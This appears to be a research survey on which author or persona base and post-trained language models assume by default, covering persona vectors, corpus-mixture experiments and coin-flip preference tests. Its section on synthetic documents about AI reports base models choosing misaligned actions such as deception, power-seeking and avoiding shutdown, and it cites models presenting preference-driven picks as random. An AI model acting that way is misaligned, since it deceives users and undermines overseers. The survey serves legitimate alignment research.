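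With enough samples from an ideal model, the average of these readings would return to the default. But greedy decoding, a low temperature, or any filter on the output would bias that average. Both studies discard answers in which the model fails to play its assigned character. Discarding them is appropriate for collecting clean examples of a pirate or a villain, but it would remove most of the evidence about which character the model plays when the prompt does not specify one.

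The default should therefore be read from the last token of the prompt. But the vector is then an average over many tokens, while the reading comes from only one, perhaps a comma. It would be better to fit the vector at the same kind of position, for instance at the fifth word of each post. Laubrock fits and reads at the same position, the last token of the prompt, but that prompt has just asked who wrote the text. The question may cause the network to compute something it would not otherwise compute.

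### Characters and authors

A model may represent the people in a text as well as its author, who can be very different from them. A direction that separates stories about honest people from stories about dishonest ones might track only the characters' honesty. On a neutral prompt, it would then measure whether a dishonest character is about to appear rather than anything about the author.

This objection is strongest against methods that describe a character in the third person, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do. It is weaker when the model answers questions in the first person as the character, because the speaker is then also the source of the words. It still applies somewhat, since a novelist can write in the first person as a villain without being one.

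One could test whether a cruelty direction tracks the author or the characters by comparing a text in which a kind writer describes a cruel character with one in which a cruel writer describes a kind character. If the first text scores higher on the direction, the direction tracks characters. If the second scores higher, it tracks authors, and if both score about equally, it may combine the two. Neither of the main persona studies reports such a test.

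Genre can distort a reading in a similar way. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* identifies a few thousand internal features in the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B whose activity rises with how story-like a text is. Switching these features off worsened prediction most on the most story-like texts and made the models' own writing less like a story. Switching off random features had much smaller effects. So base models represent a document's genre and use that representation when they write. If religious authors in a collection write more memoirs than the others, a direction for religion may partly be a direction for narrative, which is why step 1 of the procedure holds the subject matter constant.

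### The main axis of persona space

Lu and colleagues mapped the largest set of such directions. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, lawyer, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers in which the model didn't play the role. The researchers then averaged each model's activations at a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

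Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to see how the roles differ. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie at the other, close to the models' normal Assistant. Lu and colleagues also computed a similar direction by subtracting the average for all the roles from the average for the Assistant, and named it the Assistant Axis.

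To test whether this structure exists before post-training, researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers written by the post-trained version. The three main directions in the base model's activations had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the post-trained model's, where 1 means the same direction. In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes the axes of base and post-trained models as very similar.

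The base model's activations distinguish a consultant's answer from a ghost's, and they organize the difference much as the later model's do. But the base model only processed answers it was given, so this result doesn't show which character it would write as without instructions. The main axis might also partly reflect genre, since consultants write plain exposition while bards and ghosts mostly speak in fiction and verse.

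#### What the axis does in base models

Lu and colleagues then used the Assistant Axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the models the openings of self-descriptions, three about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two about character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). The model wrote 400 completions of up to 512 tokens for each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized the completions and sorted them into about ten categories.

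Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. In both models, far fewer speakers had a religious or spiritual purpose. The self-descriptions also mentioned friendliness, kindness and helpfulness more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the later models' Assistant mainly builds on kinds of helpful people that the base model already represents. The axis becomes associated with being an AI later.

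These changes show what the axis represents in a base model. To learn what the model assumes by default, we need the completions without steering, but Lu and colleagues discuss only the changes and don't describe the unsteered mixture. Their chart also covers only a selection of the categories that changed.

Steering reduced the share of speakers with a religious calling, so the unsteered completions must have included a noticeable number of them. By the same reasoning, Gemma's default speakers included outgoing people and anxious ones, and Llama's included people who call themselves creative or curious. This variety fits a mixture of human writers better than one bland character.

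The categories for purposes are mental health, coaching, religion, business, creative and technical work, medicine, education, family roles, service jobs, and a catch-all for everything else. None is specifically for AI systems. Lu and colleagues chose the categories after summarizing the completions, so speakers who present themselves as AI were probably rare, even after "I exist to", a phrase an AI could plausibly use. This is weak evidence, because such speakers could have been placed in the catch-all category.

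The judge's instructions list real estate agents, tarot readers and dating profiles as examples. If these examples come from the completions, many of the completions read like business pages or personal profiles, the kinds of web page where people write "My job is to". The default speaker would then depend heavily on the kind of page the opening suggests.

Measuring the unsteered shares properly would take little work. With 400 completions, a category with a true share of 10% would make up about 7 to 13% of the sample in 95% of experiments, which is precise enough to compare with the corpus.

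### Persona vectors early in pretraining

The directions that Lu and colleagues used came from post-trained models or from text that such models had written. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this by extracting persona vectors from base models' own writing. They used 17 of the snapshots (checkpoints) that OLMo-3-7B's developers published from throughout its training, and extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

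A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character instead. One text begins "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", followed by a question about what Alex would do after finding a neighbor's wallet. A contrasting text describes a harmless Alex. At each checkpoint, the model generated 100 continuations per trait, which GPT-4.1-mini scored for coherence and for the trait. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of text, computed from the continuations that passed. The researchers then steered the model with this vector on 20 neutral prompts, generating ten continuations for each.

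Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The network may have represented the traits sooner, but the method needs coherent text, which the earliest checkpoints could not produce. Steering towards evil reached its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results from its earliest published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through its training.

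The vectors kept changing after they first appeared, and most of the change happened early. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors for the same traits. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the early and final vectors were related, but only loosely. More of the villains also came to enjoy causing harm as training went on. A researcher who wanted to follow a default through training would therefore need a new vector at each checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in how the model represents a trait could be mistaken for a change in the author it assumes.

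Moskvoretskii and colleagues also checked whether the evil vector depends on the form of the text. They extracted it from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues in which Alex speaks and from stories about Alex, then tested each version on all three forms. The table shows how far steering raised the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
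|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (score itself) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every version of the vector affected every text format, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories could be due to chance. The direction is therefore not specific to one format. But Alex is a character in all three formats, and the person who writes about Alex never changes, so the test can't show whether the vector tracks an implied author.

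The row without steering is the study's closest measure of a default. When a prompt said nothing about Alex's morals, the model almost never made Alex evil. The scores averaged below 2 with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points, so most continuations must have scored close to zero while a few scored much higher. This again looks like a range of people, a few of them evil, though they are characters the model writes about rather than authors it assumes.

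The early onset is the most important result for the question of default authors, because it shows that text prediction alone produced directions that change how a character behaves. Both the population reading and the document reading are compatible with this result, since both allow for characters inside a text.

### The missing measurement

Lu and colleagues, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, and Laubrock all find that base models represent traits of the people in or behind a text. None of them reports where a base model's state lies along the direction for such a trait after a prompt that specifies nobody. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked the direction of each vector through training. Lu and colleagues located the default Assistant in persona space, but not a base model's default speaker. Laubrock used probes to infer traits of the author of a finished text.

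The tools for this experiment already exist. OLMo-3 would be a good choice because both its checkpoints and its training data are public. A researcher could label a random sample of documents for a few traits of their authors, such as age, religion and nationality, and fit a vector for each trait to the activations a few words into each document. They could then read r after several hundred neutral openings, sample continuations of those openings at temperature 1, and compare both results with the shares among the labeled authors.

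If r, the continuations and the corpus all agreed, this would strongly support the population reading, in which the network represents its uncertainty about the author before choosing one. If the continuations matched the corpus but r did not, the direction would probably reflect characters, genre or the peculiarities of short prompts. It would be more interesting if r and the continuations agreed with each other but differed from the corpus. Steering could then test whether the direction causes the difference, but it could not distinguish a skewed estimate of who writes from a preference of the network's own.

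## Changing the training text to see whether the default follows

An experimenter who controls the corpus can test a default more directly than by comparing a finished model with its training text. If the default is a learned estimate of who writes, a second model trained with more documents by one group should assume that group more often, and probability theory gives the amount. For two types of author, z and z′, and a prompt x,

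p(z | x) / p(z′ | x) = [p(x | z) / p(x | z′)] × [p(z) / p(z′)]

Adding more documents of the same kind by z changes only the last factor. In the invented corpus of reporters, customers and diarists, doubling the number of diaries raises the diarists' share of the documents from 10% to 18%, and the probability of a diarist after the opening word "I" from 37% to 54%. In both cases, the odds of a diarist double.

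This makes near-empty prompts more useful. The prompt "Actually," gives some evidence about its author, but if the odds of a particular author double in the corpus, they should still double after that prompt.

If the default did not move at all, there would have to be another explanation. The network might be too small to learn the group, or something other than author shares, such as a goal, might determine the voice. Models with deliberately planted goals could serve as a comparison. Movement in the right direction is weaker evidence for the population reading than it looks, because almost any account on which training text shapes a model predicts it. The population reading differs from those accounts in how far it predicts the default will move.

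### Small models with known mixtures

Andreas's toy encyclopedia had equal thirds of each author type, and the network's articles had roughly the same mix. This was a true default because the training articles had start and end markers but no author names. A plausible cause of the small excess of O-type articles (36%) is that a single stray B-type proposition turns an A-type article into one that only an O-type author could have written, so the network's errors all add to the O-type count. The excess could also be chance.

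But Andreas tested only one mixture, equal thirds. This is the least informative choice, because a network that had learned the three types but not how common they were might also produce a third of each. Retraining with six A-type authors for every three B-types and one O-type would have shown whether the network had learned the proportions.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides a better test of the amounts. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The problems don't indicate who is solving them, so the model has to divide its probability between an author who gets the solution right and one who gets it wrong. Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the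 error generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the corpus's even split scores exactly 50%.

The result depended on the kind of mistake. In one corpus, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, like the work of a pupil with a fixed misconception. Models trained on it with 418 million to 3 billion parameters scored between 49.3% and 50.7%. Smaller models scored 47 to 49% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In the other corpus, the errors were random. An 86-million-parameter model trained on it scored 59% in favor of the correct solutions, and the larger models scored about 55 to 57%.

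Krestnikov also varied the number of random wrong solutions per correct one. The last two columns show the results for the 86-million-parameter model as odds.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share, corpus | Correct share, model | Odds, corpus | Odds, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 0.25 | 0.56 |

From the first row to the last, the odds in the corpus fall by a factor of 4, while the model's odds fall by a factor of 2.3 (2.9 for solutions of equal length). So the model's default for skill shifted in the same direction as the corpus, but by less.

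The reason is unclear. Krestnikov suspected that networks favor whatever compresses best, but two experiments designed to show this did not. Predictability does seem to matter, since the share of correct answers fell below 50% when the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. It fell to 43% in a 474-million-parameter model, though that model may have been less sure of its arithmetic. The weight on one false rule of a different construction also fell, so consistency alone doesn't keep a model from discounting a mistake.

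Krestnikov does not claim that the same holds for large models. If it does, a base model would give consistent people about the right weight and careless people too little. That would fit the earlier observation that base models make typical human mistakes less often than people do.

The first version of Krestnikov's study compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. When the corpus went from one false rule to two, the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed about the same (47.9% and 47.8%), even though it won 79% of these comparisons instead of 47%. The increase looked like a preference for truth, but it happened because the probability of the wrong solutions was now split between two answers, which made each easier to beat. In the same way, comparing doctors with one particular kind of non-doctor would exaggerate how often a model assumes a doctor.

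### When a network learns a population instead of a list

These corpora had very few types of author. With more types, a network can learn the mixture in two ways. Researchers study this by training networks on sequences of examples, where all the examples in a sequence come from one hidden task, such as one linear relation between inputs and outputs. A network trained on a few tasks tends to memorize them and infer which one produced the sequence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applied linear decoders to such a network, and the results suggest that its internal vectors encode the probability of each training task. A network trained on many tasks learns a general method that also works for new tasks.

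A model could memorize 50 particular columnists or learn what columnists are like in general. In the second case, its prior is broader and includes people who resemble the real columnists but never wrote anything. The model would then depart from the exact shares in its corpus, even if it had learned the population well.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, find that the network switches sharply from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks grows. They attribute the switch to how fast different parts of the network learn, rather than to limited capacity for memorizing.

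The solution can also change during training while the corpus stays the same. In the topic mixtures of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), when there are enough topics, the general solution appears first and a specialized one later replaces it. Raventós and colleagues claimed that with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the general solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes this because its networks also kept approaching the memorized solution. With 256 or 512 tasks, they seemed to approach it faster than the general one. Two snapshots of one model could therefore have different default authors even if the mix of training text never changed.

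Imperfect learning also makes a model's probabilities match the shares in its training text less closely. According to *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), GPT-2 models underestimated the probability of sequences from an artificial language they had trained on. More data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The missing probability goes to other text, including text that no author in the corpus would write.

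The mixture of authors in a corpus also includes which traits occur together, not only how common each trait is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained a small transformer on equations by named agents, some usually right and some usually wrong. The network could extend an agent's truthfulness to operations it had not seen that agent use only when the same group of agents was truthful across operations. Every equation began with the agent's name, so the experiment did not measure a default. It does suggest that adding documents by one group can shift the default on traits those documents never show, if those traits occur with the group's other traits elsewhere in the corpus.

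### Training with the source attached

Some developers give the network the source of each document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They trained the network to predict the documents but not the domains.

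In terms of the mixture formula, labeled training teaches a model p(text | source) but not p(source), because a model that always sees the label doesn't have to learn how common each source is. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with domain labels throughout, then tested it without them. It averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests, against 55.7% for an ordinary model. When training included the unlabeled final stage, the average rose to 56.7%. These scores measure ability, not which author the model assumes, and each comes from one training run. But they show that a model can learn its sources well and still perform poorly when the prompt doesn't name one.

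Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit apparently came from showing which documents belong together rather than from the names.

Researchers can also use labels to compare the default with particular sources. Gao and colleagues put different domains before test questions and gave no worked examples. On one set of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with a trivia site's domain, and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The score without a domain was between the other two on all four tests they reported, as one would expect from a mixture of sources, and it was closer to the 4chan score on three of them.

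They also sampled 4,096 texts from the start token alone. These default samples were more toxic on average than samples with the Wikipedia domain added, and the difference was larger in the model trained with labels. The software sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, which probably left out some rarer kinds of writing.

#### Labels and short prompts

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the same problem with artificial grammars, where the true source is known. Each sequence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices. In half of the training sequences, labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The other half had blanks in place of labels. The table shows the share of sequences that the model completed grammatically when the test prompts also had blanks.

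| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Probes gave similar results. After five tokens, they identified the grammar only at about chance level in the models that had seen three or five choices, but by 50 tokens the gap had largely closed. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula, taking the label j as the hidden variable. Training with labels makes p(text | prompt, j) easier to learn and p(j | prompt) harder. The model therefore cannot infer from a short prompt which source it is continuing, but a long prompt makes the label easy to infer anyway, so training with labels then helps or at least does little harm.

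One of their results complicates this explanation. Without labels, all four models predicted the next token equally well, even five tokens into the sequence, where each had a loss of 0.8866 or 0.8867. A model that had lost information about the grammar should predict worse. Perhaps very small errors accumulated over a long sequence, or the labeled models stored the same information in a form that the probes did not detect. In the second case, a probe for the default author could also find none in a model's activations, even if the model's predictions depend on one.

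Even the model trained without labels completed no sequence grammatically from a one-token prompt, so the experiment provides little information about which author a model assumes before it has any evidence. But the results suggest that labels in a corpus could make a model's behavior after a near-empty prompt less typical of its behavior a few lines later.

### Changing the share of a real community

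Before anyone varied real training text in steps, researchers compared models trained on different corpora. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports on 10,000 texts from each model, generated from only the start token. GPT-2 and CTRL, whose corpora overlap substantially, behaved alike, and GPT-1 differed from both. The study suggests that the high toxicity of GPT-1's training corpus may explain its output. CTRL's output was much less toxic when the model was given a Wikipedia label.

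These models differ in more than their training text, and the measure was the highest toxicity in a set of samples, which is a poor guide to what share of a model's default authors are hostile. If 1% are hostile, 100 samples will include at least one hostile author 63% of the time. If 2% are, they will 87% of the time. With several hundred samples, doubling the share would barely change the measure.

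In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the corpus, with two training runs for each percentage. The toxicity of the models' continuations rose with the share of 4chan posts, up to a share of 20%.

Li and colleagues used prompts that were far from neutral, taking 3,000 from a collection meant to provoke toxic completions and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about minorities. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained without 4chan posts scored 31.2 on the first set and 41.4 on the second. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the training text, the scores were 46.1 and 49.5.

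We can roughly convert these scores to weights if we assume that they are averages over continuations, that the part of the model that imitates ordinary web text still scores 31.2, and that the part that imitates 4chan scores the maximum of 100. The 4chan part then needs a weight of 22% to produce an average of 46.1. The same reasoning gives 14% for ToxiGen. Both weights are above the 10% share, as the theory predicts for the posterior when prompts resemble hostile posts. They are only lower limits, because the weights must be higher if 4chan writers score below 100. Li and colleagues would need the score of a model trained on 4chan alone to estimate the actual weights.

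Adding the posts also changed how the network represented toxicity. Probes for toxic text became more accurate, and steering worked better. With weak steering away from toxicity, the model trained on 10% 4chan posts scored 16.3 on ToxiGen, compared with 36.3 for the model trained without them. So the added posts made hostile writers more likely by default, but also easier to steer away from. The formula at the start of this section covers only the first effect, because it assumes that the network has already learned what each type of author writes.

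### Adding text about good and bad AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on stories and articles about AI systems affects how it behaves as one. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion of longer or higher-quality text. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. For a third model, they filtered most text about AI out of the training data.

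Each question presented a situation and two possible actions for an AI, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set, which was based on textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
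|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Because the prompt included "You are an AI assistant", these base-model results show how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, not which author it assumes by default. The relevant figure is therefore the share of good behavior within text about AI, and an addition that is small relative to the whole corpus can change that share a great deal.

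Even so, the results don't fit a simple count of the documents favoring each action. In such a count, the added documents have a weight of 1 and the ordinary text on the same questions has a weight of W. If 45% of the ordinary text favors the misaligned action, the fall to 9% requires 0.45W / (W + 1) = 0.09, so W is 0.25. With the same W, the documents about badly behaved AI should have raised the rate to (0.45 × 0.25 + 1) / 1.25, or 89%. They raised it to only 51%, although the two sets had almost the same number of documents per question.

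The calculation treats choices as probabilities, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The words "AI assistant" in the prompt may fit the well-behaved systems better, which would give the documents about them more weight. Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, which may teach the model more than a plain example. Either explanation could reconcile the population reading with the gap, but only by adding a factor that the shares do not determine.

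The effect of timing is harder to explain by the number of documents. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end of base training, using about 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion, and the base models' choices moved further than when the documents were spread throughout training. Order would make no difference to an ideal learner that treats documents as independent draws from one population, and more documents would have more effect. A real network seems to give recent text extra weight, so its default may reflect the last part of the corpus more than the whole.

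Part of the effect survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on positive documents 9%. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what its training text would suggest. Tice and colleagues were able to do only one training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

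### Adding a new voice

Minder and colleagues added first-person comments to the training text instead of descriptions. Another language model read the beginnings of about 10% of the pretraining documents and wrote the comments on them, following a written set of values. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was benign. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

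After identical post-training, Minder and colleagues gave the models moral dilemmas and ranked 16 values by how often the models' choices favored them. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining. Learning and creativity ranked highest for all the others, including a model trained on the comments only at the end. This comparison is well controlled because the early and late models were trained on exactly the same tokens in a different order.

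The early model also chose risky actions less often than the late one in the dilemmas, by 19 percentage points. The gap was about 4 points for smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens. The late comments worked at least as well as the early ones against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents had more effect seems to conflict with this, but they saw that pattern in base models, on questions close to the added documents. After post-training, their model with positive documents throughout made slightly fewer misaligned choices than one that received them at the very end (13.2% against 15.2%). Late text may strongly affect immediate predictions, while early text may have a lasting effect. In both studies, the order of the documents mattered as well as their number.

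The improvement in the dilemmas also depended on post-training answers that came from the same kind of writer as the comments and included similar reflections. With the original answers from public datasets, most of the advantage disappeared. But the values came partly from the comments. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a certain article of the written values, the early model still cited it, on average 21% as often as before, while a model without the comments never cited it.

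For default authors, the most important detail is that Minder and colleagues excluded from training the special token that precedes each comment in the new voice. The network learned what the speaker says after the token, but was not trained to predict when the speaker would appear. Gao and colleagues' labeled training similarly taught p(text | source) without p(source). The comments could change what the Assistant values while barely changing which author the base model assumes after a neutral prompt. The reported evaluations were all run after post-training, so they cannot show whether that happened.

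### Direction and amount

The evidence that the default shifts in the expected direction is much stronger than the evidence that it shifts by the expected amount. Shares in the output closely matched those in the training text only in small artificial settings, with the three author types in Andreas's encyclopedia and with Krestnikov's consistent false rules, and in both cases the types were equally common. When Krestnikov varied the shares of random errors, the model's output changed less than the training shares did. With real text, more 4chan posts made models more toxic, but the prompts were provocative and nobody measured the hostile authors' share of the output. The effects of text about AI were lopsided and depended on when in training the model saw it.

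This evidence does not refute the population reading, because the large studies had other aims. But it means that researchers cannot yet reliably calculate a model's default from the author shares in its training corpus.

A direct test would use base models and a group of authors who are easy to identify, such as writers who use British spelling. The experimenter would train several models, with this group writing 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32% of each model's training documents. The documents would always come from the same pool and appear in random order without source labels. Each model would then write 5,000 texts from the start token at temperature 1. If the true share of texts in this group's style were 4%, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to tell 4% from 8%.

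The population reading predicts that the log-odds of British spelling in the samples, plotted against the log-odds in the corpus, will follow a line with a slope of 1. Krestnikov's random errors give a slope of about 0.6. If the slope is near zero in a model that can use British spelling when the prompt calls for it, then something other than author shares sets the default.

A test would have to change who wrote the training text while keeping the mix of genres fixed. Adding 4chan posts changes both the community and the kind of document, so it cannot show which of the two a model's default follows. If the spelling in the model's samples changed with the authors while the shares of news, reviews and forum posts stayed the same, a default for genre alone could not explain the change.

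## How defaults differ before and after post-training

Developers choose a post-trained model's default character and train it using more than prediction. Comparing the model with its base version therefore shows what a default can look like when it is more than an estimate of the typical author.

Post-training often has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the only one that keeps pretraining's objective of predicting text, but it uses sample conversations, and usually only the Assistant's lines count toward the training loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the network is trained on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the network generates its own answers, and a program rewards the ones it can verify as correct.

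### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues looked for the Assistant's preferences in text written from the user's side of a conversation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user message in which a coin flip decides between two tasks. Heads means finding the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program that calculates how much toxic chemical to put into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message breaks off after "it came up", so the next word is still the user's. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

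The tasks came from Anthropic's published analysis of what Sonnet 4.5 most and least prefers to do. Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 inputs. The swap keeps a general bias toward the word "heads" from looking like a preference for a task. For each input, they rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one. Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed around 50%.

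Post-trained models usually write like base models outside dialogues. For example, Opus 4.6 turned a request for a cat poem into a notebook file. Marks and colleagues report an exception. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without dialogue formatting, it always changed the subject.

There are three proposed explanations for the coin flips. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that mirror the Assistant's. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, without any character causing them to. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, including other people's lines, while the network has no preferences of its own. All three fit the result, so choosing between them requires other experiments.

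### Testing the explanations

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using ten harmless and ten harmful tasks. Nguyen varied the order of the tasks separately from the side of the coin, which gave 400 inputs. The score is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so 0 means a fair coin and 0.4 means 70% against 30%. Base models scored near zero at every size, though the largest Qwen base model leaned mildly towards the harmless task. Most post-trained models leaned further that way, and within each family the lean grew with size. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, which leaned slightly towards the harmful task. Nguyen could not identify why.

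Another possible explanation is that post-training changed what the model expects of users. Nguyen argues that this would have had the opposite effect. Safety training contains many harmful requests for the Assistant to refuse, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harm from them.

Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. The users in that training data made ordinary requests, and only the Assistant's answers were harmful. Even so, the sports and finance versions of Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the harmful task (−0.14 and −0.17), whereas the original leaned slightly towards the harmless one. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the same kinds of training cut the score from 0.62 to 0.11. Changing the Assistant's character therefore also affected how the model predicted the user's coin.

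It is therefore hard to argue that the network has fixed preferences of its own that happen to match the Assistant's. But training could change both sets of preferences together, and Nguyen's results do not distinguish this from leakage. Nguyen suggests training models to play several distinct characters and checking whether the lean changes with the character.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a way leakage could happen. They trained a probe on the activations of two post-trained models to predict which tasks the Assistant would choose, then applied it while the models played other personas. In Gemma-3-27B, an evil persona's preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's readings still correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (+0.24). Steering along the probe's direction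 also changed the choices of all six personas they tested. The preferences of different characters therefore seem to share part of their internal representation, so training the Assistant's preferences could plausibly affect other speakers too.

Gilg and colleagues also considered whether a single agent plays all the personas. If so, probes trained on several personas might detect preferences common to all of them, but the researchers found no clear sign of any. This is some evidence against the network having preferences of its own, although the probes could only detect preferences that affect choices between tasks.

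In the Assistant's own turn, its preferences still influence its choice when a user asks for a random one. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to break a tie for a user by picking randomly between two leisure activities. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked activities they had said they preferred, while mostly presenting the choice as random. All three explanations predict this because the Assistant is choosing. The coin-flip test is more informative because the user is speaking.

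### What a fair coin leaves open

The coin-flip tests use tasks that the Assistant likes or dislikes. A base model that treats the coin as fair shows no sign of the Assistant's preferences, but it could have others. For example, the tests would detect a preference for outcomes that lead to more predictable text only if the two kinds of task differed in how predictable their answers are.

Sonnet 4.5's base model stayed around 50% on most individual inputs, not just on average, so it probably has no strong preference of any kind among those ten tasks. A broader test would use outcomes unrelated to harm, such as a long or short answer, prose or code, and a conversation that continues or ends.

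A skew toward heads or tails would not prove a preference either. Coins in stories often land the way the plot requires, so an ideal predictor of human text could depart from 50% without having a preference.

Nguyen also found a bias inside a base model that is much weaker at its output. Nguyen used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In OLMo's 32-billion-parameter base model, the score rose to 0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the network and fell to 0.10 at the output. Nguyen interprets this as a preference for harmless tasks that the final layers mostly cancel. Alternatively, the model may have learned from text to associate pleasant tasks with likely outcomes, and the final layers may correct for this because the prompt describes a coin flip.

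### Settling on a topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how much a model's answers vary when the user lets it choose the topic. They wrote eight prompts. One was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other seven asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1, from a post-trained model and from its base version.

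For all eight prompts, the base model's answers covered more topics than the post-trained model's, and its most common topic accounted for a smaller share of them. After post-training, the model's 50 answers were less like those of 50 people and more like those of one person asked 50 times. When nearly every sample has the same topic, the topic is in effect fixed before the model writes the first word.

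Asvin G. and Lindsey then used prefills to force a topic. When "Haggis is" began the answer to the food prompt, the post-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the answer than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. This would make sense if the model had planned to write about another food. The base model showed the opposite pattern. They suggest that the prefill narrowed a continuation that had been open. But the same prefill appeared in both conditions, so its narrowing effect does not fully explain the difference.

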